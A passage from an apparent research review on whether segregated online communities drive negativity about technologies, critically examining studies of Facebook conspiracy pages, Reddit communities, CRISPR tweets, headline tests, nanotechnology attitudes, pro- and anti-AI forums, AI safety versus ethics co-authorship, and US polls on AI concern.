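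The same rule makes it hard to say what happened when the two camps met. Committed users from both sides commented on fewer than 3% of posts. Of these shared threads, 60% had a negative average, compared with 54% of threads on conspiracy pages. But only 48% of the individual comments in them were negative, about the same as on conspiracy pages. That share could still indicate hostility if many of the shared threads were on science pages, where comments are usually milder, but Zollo and colleagues don't report how many were.

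Del Vicario, Vivaldo and colleagues (2016), in *Echo Chambers*, analysed the same comments, so their results are not independent confirmation. They also found that more active users were more negative, and concluded that such users shift towards negativity faster. They based the second conclusion on a daily count of negative comments minus positive ones. Someone who writes one negative and one neutral comment a day scores 1, while someone who writes ten of each scores 10, although their comments are no more negative on average. Neither study followed individuals to see whether their comments became more negative over time.

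Del Vicario and colleagues also report that people hardly ever left either community. More than 99% of the movement in and out was inward. But they counted members as leaving only if they commented often enough on the other type of page, so people who lost interest and stopped commenting still counted as members.

Friendships were divided in the same way as likes. In their review of this research, *Misinformation spreading on Facebook*, Zollo and Quattrociocchi (2017) report that at least three-quarters of a committed user's friends had the same leaning, and that the share was higher for more active users. The most active users therefore had the highest share of like-minded friends and also wrote the most negative comments. We would expect this if closed communities made people negative, but other explanations fit just as well.

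### Three explanations for the same pattern

A closed community may make its members more negative. New members might copy the angry tone of the comments they read, hear fewer reassuring facts than before and gradually become more worried.

A community may also seem more negative because its angry members write more. Suppose that one member in five is angry and writes ten negative comments, while the other four write one neutral comment each. Ten of the 14 comments are then negative, although 80% of the members are calm and nobody has become more negative. Similarly, long threads could be more negative because infuriating stories attract more comments, and angrier ones, from the start. Zollo and colleagues conclude that the length of a discussion affects its tone. To show this, they would have to check that the first few comments in long threads were no more negative than those in short ones.

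Events outside the group may also anger everyone at once. A scandal at a vaccine company could lead to more comments, and angrier ones, in several communities whose members never read each other's posts.

These explanations can all be true at once, since an event could anger people who then join a group that makes them angrier. But each would produce a different pattern over time. If the group changes its members, people's comments should become more negative after they join, and more so than the comments of similar people who didn't join. If selection explains the pattern, future members should already be more negative than other people before they join. If events explain it, unconnected communities should become more negative in the same weeks.

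### Before and after joining

Reddit is a good place to study these differences because researchers can read what the same person wrote in many forums over several years. *The Radicalization Pipeline* (2026) compares users' posts before and after they became active in incel communities, forums for men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. Future members already wrote more toxic posts than a baseline group of other users, which is clear evidence of selection.

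After people joined the incel community, their toxicity rose most in forums about social issues, but fell in forums about personal development. Before joining, they posted on Reddit mostly about relationships, entertainment, mental health and gaming. Afterwards, their most common subjects were relationships and social issues. Moving from gaming forums to arguments about social issues could make someone's posts ruder on average even if the incel community had no direct effect. Comparing posts on the same subject deals with this problem, but it can't rule out a third cause. A painful breakup, for example, could lead someone to join and also make them angrier everywhere.

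There is better evidence that communities influence how their members write. *Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities* (2026) reviews research on newcomers, including a 2019 study by Srinivasan and colleagues of toxicity on Reddit. Newcomers tended to match the toxicity of whichever community they joined, which suggests that people don't have a fixed level of rudeness. Newcomers seem to have less influence on communities. Another group of researchers found no significant change in the language of several Reddit forums after the site added them to its default feed and large numbers of new users arrived.

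Matching the group doesn't always make people more negative, because a newcomer to a polite forum should become more polite. It also may not change what people believe. In a 1955 experiment by Solomon Asch, which Zollo and Quattrociocchi describe, people had to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. They normally made mistakes less than 1% of the time, but this rose to 36.8% when other members of their group had given a wrong answer. Some may have gone along with the group while privately disagreeing. Similarly, a new member of an anti-vaccine forum may sound angrier there without becoming more worried.

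After the financier Jeffrey Epstein died in jail in 2019, Reddit's homepage made a conspiracy community on the site much more visible, and outsiders suddenly arrived. *Effects of Algorithmic Visibility on Conspiracy Communities* (2025) reports that toxicity among established members fell sharply and stayed lower. They may have behaved better in front of a larger audience, or moderators may have become stricter. But the death itself also shifted discussion toward crime and violence and away from government and religion, so it is hard to credit the whole improvement to the outsiders.

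The same study found that people who discovered the community through the homepage left sooner than those who had found it on their own after Epstein's arrest. This fits selection that happens after people arrive. Many different people may pass through a community, but those who stay may be mostly those who were already interested in what it offers. A snapshot of active members would make the community look more influential than it is, because it would miss the visitors who weren't persuaded and left.

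All of these studies measured language, and none concerned a technology. They suggest that selection and influence both occur, but they don't show how much each would contribute to fear of GM crops or vaccines.

### When researchers choose the groups

Hobolt, Lawall and Tilley (2023), in *The Polarizing Effect of Partisan Echo Chambers*, dealt with selection by deciding who talked to whom. In autumn 2021, 724 supporters of the Labour and Conservative parties in England joined the experiment on Zoom and watched a five-minute video about the Conservative government's plan to change the asylum system. Most then discussed the plan for 30 minutes in groups of six to eight, with a facilitator who intervened as little as possible. A few went straight to the final survey.

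About half of the 86 groups contained supporters of only one party, and the rest had equal numbers from both. The researchers assigned people by the alphabetical order of their first names, which should be unrelated to how they would respond to the discussion. They didn't tell participants which party the others supported, though most people in the like-minded groups guessed that the others voted as they did.

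Before the discussions, support for the plan averaged 7.8 among Conservatives and 2.2 among Labour supporters, on a scale from 0 to 10. Afterwards, the gap between the parties was well over one point wider in the like-minded groups than it would have been in mixed ones. This is a large difference for a half-hour conversation between strangers, especially on an issue that already divided the parties so much.

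Affective polarisation also rose in the like-minded groups. Hobolt and colleagues measured it as the difference between a person's ratings of their own party and the other party, each out of 100. People from like-minded groups were about 5 points more polarised afterwards than people from mixed groups, or a little less than a quarter of a standard deviation. According to a footnote, polarisation rose by about 2 points in the like-minded groups and fell by 3.2 in the mixed ones, so most of the difference came from the mixed groups becoming less polarised.

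That division is less certain than the 5-point total. Everyone watched the video and answered the same questions twice, and either could have changed the ratings. If together they lowered polarisation by 1 point in every group, for example, like-minded discussion raised it by 3 points and mixed discussion lowered it by about 2. The difference between the two types of group would still be 5 points.

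Conservatives who discussed the immigration plan with other Conservatives became more supportive of it than those in mixed groups, while Labour supporters who talked to each other became less supportive. Like-minded discussion seems to strengthen whatever the group already thinks, so it should make a group of gene-editing enthusiasts more enthusiastic. The effect on feelings was consistent among Labour supporters but not statistically significant among Conservatives. Hobolt and colleagues tentatively suggest that people whose party is out of power react more strongly. If so, campaigners who have lost a fight over a new technology might be more affected than those who have won, but nobody has tested this.

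In a survey by the same researchers, Conservatives who thought almost all their friends voted Conservative were over 20 points more polarised than those whose friends were evenly mixed. The experiment produced only about a quarter of that difference. The rest isn't necessarily due to selection, because friends can influence each other for years. On the other hand, participants completed the final survey straight after a single conversation, and its effect might fade within days.

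### Older experiments on group polarisation

Psychologists noticed much earlier that discussion can move a whole group in one direction. In an experiment by James Stoner, people chose how to deal with 12 problems, first alone and then as a group. Of 13 groups, 12 shifted towards taking greater risks, which psychologists called the "risky shift". This suggests that talking in groups doesn't always make people more fearful.

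Hobolt and colleagues review several explanations for such shifts. People give more weight to arguments for their own side, adjust their opinions to fit the group, and feel less torn about an opinion after hearing others repeat it. Any of these could happen in a group of sceptics or a group of supporters.

But like-minded groups don't always become more extreme. Hobolt and colleagues also cite experiments by Grönlund, Herne and Setälä and by Esterling, Fung and Lee in which discussion made even like-minded groups less polarised. The organisers had encouraged respect and openness to other opinions. So a closed group's effect depends partly on how its members talk. A patients' group that invites doubts about a new treatment may affect its members differently from one that rewards the angriest post, even if both contain only sceptics.

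### Bad news from outside the group

Events can turn a debate negative without any change in who talks to whom. Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Public Opinion on CRISPR-Cas9*, analysed about 1.3 million English-language tweets, including retweets, that mentioned CRISPR from January 2013 to May 2019. A program trained on human labels classed 52% as positive, 40% as neutral and 7.5% as negative. The program was least reliable on negative tweets, and human readers often disagreed about a tweet's tone, so the exact shares are uncertain.

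The researchers then calculated the average tone of the positive and negative tweets over each seven-day period and matched the busiest periods to the news:

| Event | Tone of tweets |
|---|---|
| First use of CRISPR in humans, November 2016 | No significant change |
| Correction of a mutation in human embryos, 2017 | No drop |
| Study warning of serious side effects, July 2018 | Clear drop |
| Birth of gene-edited babies announced, November 2018 | Strong drop, with the most tweets of any event |
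| Old story about malicious software in DNA returns, February 2019 | Largest drop |

The Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited the genes of twin girls when they were embryos. After their birth, many scientists too condemned the experiment as unethical and harmful, so much of the negativity that followed was a reaction to something that had really gone wrong. Tweets about embryos were also much more negative than tweets about plants or animals throughout the period, which suggests that people were objecting to particular uses of gene editing rather than to all of it.

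*Comparison of public discussions of gene editing on social media* found that posts about gene editing peaked on Twitter on 26 November 2018, the day after He Jiankui's announcement, and on Weibo a day later. Discussion then fell rapidly on both. Because the two platforms have largely separate users, a shared event explains the timing much better than anything about either network.

The last drop in the table is harder to explain by an event alone. It came in February 2019, when people again shared a story from August 2017 about biohackers who had stored malicious software in DNA. They discussed it much more negatively the second time. Müller and colleagues suggest that the gene-edited babies had changed how people saw the technology. This would fit the social amplification framework, in which people respond to what they think an event signals. News of the babies may instead have drawn new,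 more critical people into the discussion. The researchers analysed tweets without following the users who wrote them, so they can't tell whether people changed their minds or different people joined in.

There was also a slow decline between the peaks and dips. On average, the balance between positive and negative tweets worsened by 0.061 a year on a scale from −1 to 1, equivalent to about three in every hundred tweets switching from positive to negative each year. Tweets that used both CRISPR and the hashtag #gmo went from mildly positive in 2016 to slightly negative in 2019. Segregation could have contributed to this decline, or to the size of the drops, by making people hear the bad news repeatedly from their own side, but Müller and colleagues didn't map who was connected to whom. A closed group may also partly explain the high starting point, because the scientists whom Crossland-Marr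 and colleagues later found at the centre of the debate mostly shared good news about CRISPR.

### Headlines and clicks

News outlets have their own reasons to stress the negative. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) used experiments that the website Upworthy ran on its readers between 2013 and 2015. Upworthy wrote several headlines for the same story, showed them to different readers at random and counted the clicks. The main analysis covered 12,448 of these experiments, with 53,699 headlines seen more than 205 million times. Because the story stayed the same, a difference in clicks had to come from the presentation.

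In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, while each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These changes are relative to an average click rate of 1.39%, so a negative word added about three clicks for every 10,000 times a headline appeared. The effect on any one reader is tiny, but it gives editors who test their headlines a reason to keep choosing the more negative version.

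Words associated with sadness increased clicks, words associated with fear reduced them, and words associated with anger had no clear effect, so the results don't show that people prefer to be frightened. Robertson and colleagues had expected both fear and anger to attract readers. They point out that clicking is private, whereas people who share a story also think about how it makes them look, so fear and anger may matter more for sharing. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports that people also tend to favour negative articles when they share from news sites.

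The Upworthy readers chose headlines individually, with no group to impress or agree with. Their choices could make public discussion of a technology more negative even if sceptics and supporters mixed freely, as could the negativity people add when they retell a story. However, Upworthy had no technology category and was known for headlines designed to attract clicks, so the size of the effect may differ for a newspaper's report on gene editing.

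### The values people bring with them

People can also divide over a technology before they have discussed it with anyone. For *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008), Kahan, Braman and colleagues surveyed 1,862 Americans in December 2006, when more than 80% had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. About 1,500 of them read only a neutral definition. The other 350 or so also read a paragraph on possible benefits, such as stronger materials and better treatments for disease, and one on possible risks, such as harm from breathing in tiny particles.

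Everyone then rated the risks against the benefits on a scale from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks). The researchers had also asked about people's values. "Hierarchical individualists" respect authority and free markets, while "egalitarian communitarians" care more about equality and shared responsibility.

| Average rating | Definition only | With balanced information |
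|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |

The information barely changed the overall average but moved the two groups in opposite directions. Kahan and colleagues argue that people more easily believe an activity is safe if they admire it. Someone who admires private business tends to doubt warnings that might justify regulating it, while someone who blames business for inequality tends to believe them.

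This looks like biased assimilation. In the model by Dandekar and colleagues, the bias comes from people's existing opinions. Here it must have come from their more general values, because without the extra information the two groups had almost the same opinion of nanotechnology. A debate could therefore polarise even if it started with no disagreement about the technology and no separate camps.

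The shifts were small, 0.16 points in each direction on the four-point scale. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find a difference in the predicted direction. They compared people who had the information with others who didn't, so they didn't observe anyone changing their mind.

The same survey contains a good example of selection among supporters of a technology. Of the people who already knew something about nanotechnology, 81% thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. People who worry less about risks in general, or who admire business and technology, were probably more interested in learning about it. The published version, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (Kahan and colleagues, 2009), calls the more optimistic reading, that people will become more supportive as they learn more, the "familiarity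 hypothesis". But those who knew about nanotechnology were also less worried about mad cow disease, nuclear power and private gun ownership, and reading about nanotechnology can't have calmed their fears of mad cow disease.

Values and segregation can still work together. Kahan and Rejeski (2009), in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, describe a second experiment, in which fictional experts argued for or against nanotechnology. People tended to side with the expert who seemed to share their values, whatever position that expert took. Kahan and Rejeski expect such divisions to reinforce themselves, because people trust others who share their values, and those others have usually reached the same conclusion. If friends also tend to share values, a worried person will hear the case against a technology mainly from the people they trust most. Their community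 would look closed and negative, but its members' values would explain both why they came together and why they were worried.

### What share of the negativity comes from segregation?

Nobody can calculate from these studies what percentage segregation contributes. The experiment by Hobolt and colleagues gives good reason to think it contributes something, since changing only the make-up of a group changed people's opinions and feelings. But Hobolt and colleagues measured attitudes to an asylum policy and to political parties, Robertson and colleagues counted clicks, and Kahan and colleagues asked people to weigh risks against benefits. These measures can't be converted into a common unit and compared.

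The Facebook studies used the same measure for two communities. On science pages, 30% of comments were negative, and the share was 19 points higher on conspiracy pages. Users in both communities were mostly one-sided, so neither figure shows how negative people would be in an open community. The gap must come from something other than segregation alone, such as the topics, the people or the habits of each community.

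Even with better data, there might be no single share of the negativity due to segregation, because causes can multiply each other's effects. Suppose a food scandal raises the share of negative comments about GM crops by 10 points in a mixed network and by 15 points in a segregated one. Removing the segregation would prevent a third of the 15-point rise, but removing the scandal would prevent all of it. To measure the effect of segregation, researchers would need to survey people about GM crops before and after the same scandal, in networks that were more or less segregated for reasons unrelated to their members' opinions.

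## Are arguments about AI divided into echo chambers?

Many online communities about AI are one-sided and hostile to the other side, and AI researchers mostly write papers with people from their own camp. It is less clear whether either group is cut off from opposing views, because most of the evidence concerns what people write rather than what they read. National polls show that far more people worry about AI than belong to any community devoted to opposing it.

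### Tweets from before ChatGPT

People were arguing about AI online long before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. *Public sentiments on the fourth industrial revolution* (Abbonato, 2024) covers about 90,000 tweets that some 25,000 users in six European countries posted about AI, robots, blockchain, virtual reality and similar technologies between 2006 and 2019. Over time, neutral tweets became rarer, positive and negative ones became more common, and overall sentiment became slightly more positive.

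Abbonato estimated that just over 6% of these users might be in an echo chamber. Software rated the tone of tweets by each user's followers and by the accounts the user followed. Abbonato counted a user as possibly in an echo chamber if these contacts' average score for one tone was above 0.6.

The result depends heavily on that threshold, and tone isn't the same as opinion. The method could count people who shared cheerful videos of robots as an echo chamber but miss people who calmly agreed that AI would destroy jobs. Abbonato also found users through their likes, retweets and comments on newspapers' tweets, so the sample leaves out people who ignore the mainstream press. The 6% is therefore a poor baseline for judging whether the debate has since become more closed.

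### Hostile communities on Reddit

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, collected 931,640 posts made in 25 Reddit communities between ChatGPT's release and June 2026. Twenty-one of the communities exist to oppose, support or argue about AI, and the other four discuss AI in general. About 336,000 posts remained after the researchers discarded those that had been deleted or had almost no text. They then used a language model to classify whether each remaining post was toxic and, if so, whom or what it mainly attacked.

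| Type of community | Posts analysed | Toxic | Main target of toxic posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI | 14,433 | 35.6% | Opponents of AI (67.2%) |
| Anti-AI | 41,447 | 29.1% | Supporters of AI (46.5%) |
| Mixed | 8,896 | 24.7% | Both sides about equally (39.0% and 41.2%) |
| General | 270,869 | 4.4% | AI systems and companies (67.5%) |

Across the communities devoted to the conflict, 30.0% of posts were toxic, almost seven times the rate in the general ones. Labelling errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap. In a check against human readers, about a quarter of the posts the model labelled toxic weren't, but it also missed about a fifth of those that were, so the errors roughly cancelled out.

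Part of the gap comes from how Zhang and colleagues chose the 21 communities. They picked them because people go there to support, oppose or argue about AI, whereas someone posting on r/ChatGPT may just want help with a task. The comparison therefore doesn't show that joining one of these communities makes people ruder.

The supporters were at least as hostile as the opponents. Multiplying the figures in the table gives about 24% of all posts in pro-AI communities as toxic attacks on AI's opponents, compared with about 14% of posts in anti-AI communities as toxic attacks on AI's supporters. Opponents also attacked AI itself. In r/clankers, named after a term of abuse for AI systems, 84% of toxic posts attacked the systems. The overall difference in toxicity between the two sides was not statistically significant when each community counted once.

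One community, r/DefendingAIArt, accounted for 94% of the pro-AI posts in the analysis, so the results for supporters are mostly about people defending AI-generated art. Engineers or investors who are enthusiastic about AI may behave differently.

All these figures cover only the posts that start discussions, not the replies, so they show how hostile people are but not who hears from whom. A post mocking artists who oppose AI might reach only other supporters of AI, or it might draw hundreds of angry replies from the artists. A network of replies would look closed in the first case and open in the second, as in the Dutch dispute, where most ties between the sides were hostile.

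Arguments about AI show some signs of separation. Only about 14% of the posts analysed from the conflict communities were in the two mixed ones, so most were in communities for one side, though a person can post in several communities. Some moderators also keep opponents out. In 2023, the moderators of one anti-AI community announced that they were banning AI supporters by hand because the bots that normally did this were down. In 2026, a user asked why a pro-AI community didn't have a bot to ban members of anti-AI communities.

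Such bans come closer to Nguyen's idea of an echo chamber than rude posts do, because they exclude people for the side they belong to, whatever they say. But we can't tell from two examples how common the practice is, and people banned from posting in a public forum can still read it.

The toxic share of posts rose from 24.3% in 2023 to 30.3% in 2024, then stayed between about 27% and 35% every month. If closed communities made their members ever more hostile, we might expect it to have kept rising. Meanwhile, the number of posts the researchers could analyse grew from 124 in January 2023 to 4,712 in January 2026. When ChatGPT's new image generator set off an argument in March 2025 about pictures in the style of the Japanese film company Studio Ghibli, the number of posts rose by 141%, but the toxic share hardly changed. This looks like amplification in the sense of greater reach, without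 greater negativity. However, Zhang and colleagues didn't follow individuals, so long-standing members could have become angrier while milder newcomers kept the average steady.

### Do complaints about AI attract more attention?

In *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students*, Yüce, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied about 253,000 posts and comments on AI in 26 education communities on Reddit from November 2022 to April 2026. They sorted these into 17 themes and used software to rate how positive or negative their tone was. More negative themes tended to draw more comments. The rank correlation between tone and the average number of comments was −0.72, where −1 would mean that the more negative of any two themes always had the higher average.

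| Theme | Typical tone | Comments per post |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers' immediate reactions to AI | −0.61 | 37.5 |
| Dealing with students' misconduct | −0.56 | 35.5 |
| AI replacing whole professions | −0.41 | 8.0 |
| Using AI for everyday tasks | 0.14 | 10.6 |
| Choosing an AI tool | 0.17 | 4.7 |

This could help a negative story last longer, since a discussion with many replies gives people more reasons to come back. But the tone scores include comments, so angry replies could make a theme look negative even if the original posts were calm. The themes also get different kinds of reply, since one good answer may settle a question about which tool to use, while a student falsely accused of cheating needs advice and sympathy.

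Posts about AI replacing whole professions were clearly negative but received only eight comments on average. Yüce and colleagues suggest that people respond more to immediate personal problems than to distant threats to society. If so, a lecturer's story about one student's essay may prompt more discussion than a prediction of mass unemployment.

Yüce and colleagues also measured how often teaching staff and students took part in the same threads, which can't be learned from the data on toxic posts. They used software to infer each person's role from their posts. Both groups took part in only 17.4% of threads, but that figure includes threads with just one post or comment about AI, where two people could not have met. Among the threads they compared that had at least two such posts or comments, about 45% were mixed. The true share may be lower, because the software agreed with human readers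 about someone's role only around 60% of the time, and one mistake can make a thread look mixed.

About a third of the mixed threads dealt with AI detection or misconduct. In these disputes an accused student and a suspicious lecturer both have a reason to take part. Much of the contact went only one way, and only 22.9% of mixed threads contained replies in both directions between staff and students.

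Yüce and colleagues also report more contact between staff and students in the more negative themes. This correlation wasn't statistically significant across the 13 themes they first tested (−0.47). It reached −0.72 when they excluded the most negative theme because it wasn't related to higher education. The evidence that conflict brings the two groups together is therefore weaker than the evidence that negative themes get more replies.

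Staff and students were almost equally negative in mixed threads, so the two groups can't be treated as sceptics and supporters of AI. A student angry about faulty detection software and a lecturer angry about AI-written essays could easily agree that universities were better off before ChatGPT. The figures show that people in different roles meet, but not how often people with different opinions of AI do.

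### Do users defend their favourite AI company?

Enthusiasts for a product might form an echo chamber in which they praise it to each other and ignore its faults. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, examined 20 Reddit communities about AI products from October 2022 to December 2025. They used a language model to classify posts that mentioned a single AI model as positive, neutral or negative about it.

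A community can be separate from others without being loyal to the product it formed around. About 93% of these posts about models from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, were in communities centred on Claude. Yet 36.7% of the posts there were negative, compared with 28.7% in the other communities. The shares of positive posts were similar, at 25.1% and 27.0%.

People probably report faults on a product's own forum and mention the product elsewhere when comparing it with others. Timing may also have contributed to the gap. Posts about Anthropic's models became much less negative between late 2023 and late 2025, so the gap would be misleading if most outside posts came late in that period.

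More importantly, the other communities were also forums for people interested in AI, such as r/ChatGPT and r/LocalLLaMA. Someone who complains about a cut to their Claude usage limit may be complaining because they want to use Claude more. Claude's users could constantly criticise Anthropic and still form an echo chamber about whether AI is good for society. The result is evidence against home communities being loyal to a company, but it is little evidence of whether their members listen to people who distrust AI as a whole.

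The same data show how quickly a community's tone can change. In the 46 days after OpenAI released GPT-5, the negative share of posts about OpenAI's models was 10.3 percentage points higher than in the 46 days before. Many users were upset at losing an older model, GPT-4o. The number of posts grew by only a fifth, so newcomers are unlikely to explain the whole change. After the release of GPT-5.1, the negative share fell by 4.3 points. As in the gene-editing debate, the tone changed after events outside the community.

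### Are AI safety and AI ethics separate camps?

Researchers who warn about AI are divided into two groups, which tell different negative stories about it. AI safety researchers mostly study how to control powerful systems and prevent disasters, including human extinction, while AI ethics researchers mostly study harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions about people.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified each paper by counting words associated with AI safety and words associated with AI ethics. Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, contained words from both lists. They then built a network of the 4,564 researchers with at least two papers, linking people who had written a paper together. They report that 83.1% of these links were within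 one field.

The paper also reports that 73.5% of safety researchers' ties were with other safety researchers and 68.2% of ethics researchers' ties were with other ethics researchers. These three percentages are consistent with about 47 of every 100 ties being within safety, 36 within ethics and 17 between the two. If ties formed at random, about 51% would be between researchers in the same field. That gives a Coleman index of about 0.66, compared with roughly 0.5 for reposts about GM crops on Weibo.

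But the method makes some of this segregation inevitable. Roytburg and Miller labelled people by the papers they wrote, and used the same papers to decide who was connected to whom. If two people have written all their papers together, they must have the same label. Every shared paper makes both people more likely to get the same label, even if they chose each other without caring about the subject. Roytburg and Miller compared the network with copies in which they shuffled the labels, but shuffling breaks the link between labels and papers, so the comparison can't correct for this.

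The 83.1% figure also doesn't show how much the two fields overlap. Across their papers, 51% of authors in the network had used words from both lists. An author with only safety papers and an author with only ethics papers cannot have written a paper together, so every tie between the fields must involve at least one of these mixed authors, whom the analysis placed on one side or the other. Some may count as mixed only because of a stray word in one abstract. Others have probably worked in both fields, which would be unusual for members of rival echo chambers.

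Roytburg and Miller argue that the connection between AI safety and AI ethics research depends on a few people. The best-connected 5% of authors were on 88.1% of the shortest paths between researchers in the two fields. But the figure was still 86.4% when the field labels were assigned at random, so nearly all of this concentration arises because a few researchers have very many co-authors. Removing the 100 best-connected authors raised the share of ties within one field only from 83.1% to 85.8%, although removing 400 raised it to 90.7%.

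Another of their tests gives better evidence of a gap. They measured the share of pairs of safety and ethics researchers who were linked by a chain of at most five co-author ties. It was 16.9%, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. The fields are somewhat further apart than would be expected by chance, but they are still connected.

The separation between AI safety and AI ethics may be little more than ordinary specialisation. Heart surgeons mostly write papers with other heart surgeons, because they know the same methods and work in the same hospitals. To find out whether AI safety and AI ethics are unusually separate, researchers would need the same figures for two neighbouring fields whose researchers have no quarrel with each other, such as computer vision and speech recognition.

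Some ethics researchers say that talk of extinction takes money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Some engineers find the recommendations of AI ethics too vague to build into a system. These disputes could discourage people from working together, but they also suggest that each side knows what the other thinks. Co-authorship can't show whether researchers read each other's work or consider it fairly. Citations might show this, if someone checked whether researchers cite the other field's papers to use them or only to dismiss them.

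### How common is concern about AI?

Most Americans belong to neither research field and have probably never posted in an anti-AI community, yet many of them are worried. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys and found more negative than positive views in all of them. In a Pew Research Center survey, 52% of people were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose a middle answer. Roser warns that wording affects the results, because many people choose a middle answer when a survey offers one.

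Other polls from autumn 2026 found similar views. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) covers the same poll and describes concern about jobs in both main parties. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% are concerned about a potential threat to human survival.

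People can be concerned about AI without rejecting it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow the development of AI but not stop it, and were optimistic about its scientific uses. Many of the people in Pew's 52% may use a chatbot every day.

Based on Pew's survey, if Americans chose their contacts at random, about 85% of the contacts who leaned one way or the other would be more concerned than excited about AI. So finding that worried people mostly know other worried people would be evidence of an echo chamber only if the share was well above 85%.

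### Could small groups be behind widespread concern?

The polls give a reason to doubt that echo chambers are to blame for most worry about AI. The 15 anti-AI communities that Zhang and colleagues studied produced about 114,000 posts in three and a half years, while the worried 52% in Pew's poll represent well over 100 million adults. Even if a different person had written every post, the writers would make up fewer than one in a thousand of those who are worried. Many more people read such communities than post in them, and other platforms have similar communities, but it is hard to believe that most worried Americans learned their views in one.

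The argument counts against the claim that most worried people belong to small closed groups, but not against the claim that their worries started there. In Törnberg's simulations, a story that took hold in a closed group could then spread to most people outside it. The poll results would look the same whether a story had spread this way, come from the news or occurred to millions of people independently.

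*Memes > Doom*, a June 2026 report on about 25,000 TikTok and YouTube videos from that year, provides some evidence about where the stories come from. The researchers searched for words linked to positive or negative feelings about AI, and used language models to sort the videos by attitude and subject. Among videos that resisted AI, the most common subjects, weighted by views, were the theft of creative work (22%), deepfakes and misinformation (19%) and job losses (13%). Threats to humanity's existence made up 8%. According to the report, many of the most popular videos in this last group "trickled down" from a small community of people worried about extinction, often as clips of well-known figures such as the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

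This fits the idea that a small group's story can reach a large audience, but the researchers inferred it from the videos' content and didn't trace who had passed them to whom. A famous scientist can also reach millions of people through a single interview, without a closed group repeating the message first. That looks more like the work of an amplification station, in the social amplification framework, than a complex contagion spreading out of an echo chamber. A warning also isn't wrong just because it starts with a few specialists, who are often the first to notice a real danger.

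Almost three-quarters of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about AI's threat to human survival, yet existential threats accounted for only a small part of the views of videos against AI. People may worry about extinction without wanting to watch videos about it, or few of them may think about it until a pollster raises it. If the second explanation is right, the 73% measures how plausible the threat sounds more than how far the story has spread.

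Videos that embraced AI outnumbered those that resisted it by about three to one, but 43% of the views in the first group went to memes and visual effects, such as dancing animals. People can enjoy these and still fear that AI will take their jobs, so the ratio doesn't show that supporters dominate the debate. If memes and visual effects also made up 43% of the videos in that group, leaving them out would lower the ratio to about 1.7 to 1. In polls, only 9% of Americans are more excited than concerned about AI, so most of the people who watch and make these videos are unlikely to belong to an enthusiasts' echo chamber.

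### What closed groups might explain instead

Closed groups may explain how strongly people feel better than they explain whether people worry at all. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans. If people mostly talk to others who share their politics, Democrats will hear more from very worried people than Republicans will. Those conversations could then widen the gap, as happened when Hobolt and colleagues brought together supporters of the same British party.

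The party gap could also arise because Democrats and Republicans have different views about regulating business, or because they distrust different politicians and company owners. A single poll can't separate these causes, and the gap doesn't show who talks to whom. The case for echo chambers would be stronger if Democrats with mostly Democratic friends became more worried over time than Democrats who started out equally worried but had friends in both parties.

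Disputes over data centres would be a good test of where negative stories begin, because each dispute has a place and a date. Energy and data centres accounted for 6% of views of the videos that resisted AI. In one video, someone complained that a company was turning beautiful farmland into a data centre, an opinion they could have formed by seeing the site themselves. Another video claimed that AI was draining fresh water so fast that bottled water would disappear within a couple of years. Repeated retelling might produce this kind of exaggeration, but it could equally be one person's attempt to attract viewers.

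Researchers could tell these possibilities apart by recording what residents near a proposed site say about noise, water and electricity bills before and after national campaigners take an interest. If a distinctive claim about water appears first in an anti-AI community and then reaches the town through people who belong to both, the community probably helped to spread it. If residents of several unconnected towns raise the same objection as soon as a company applies for planning permission, the building is the more likely cause. The wording would also help, because people who copy a claim tend to repeat its mistakes.

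## Does seeing the other side's posts reduce polarisation?

Hearing mostly from their own side may make people more hostile, so researchers have tried changing what appears in people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and Twitter (now X). The effects were small. Some changes made people feel slightly warmer towards the other side, but none clearly brought the two sides' opinions closer together, and one seems to have pushed them apart. All of these trials studied Democrats and Republicans in the United States, so they are only indirect evidence about disputes over GM crops, vaccines or AI.

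### Paying people to follow the other side

Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, surveyed 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later, they offered a randomly chosen group of them $11 to follow an automated account, or bot, for a month. They told this group the bot would repost 24 messages a day, but not what the messages would be about. Democrats got a bot that reposted messages from conservative politicians, commentators, media organisations and campaign groups, while Republicans got a liberal one. Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the bot's posts.

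The trial measured opinions rather than feelings, by asking people before and after it how far they agreed with ten statements about policy. Republicans who received the offer ended up 0.12 points (about a tenth of a standard deviation) more conservative on a seven-point scale than those who didn't. Democrats who received it ended up 0.02 points more liberal, which could easily be chance. The evidence that the parties reacted differently is borderline. The published figures imply that a difference this large would appear about one time in 20 if both had reacted the same way.

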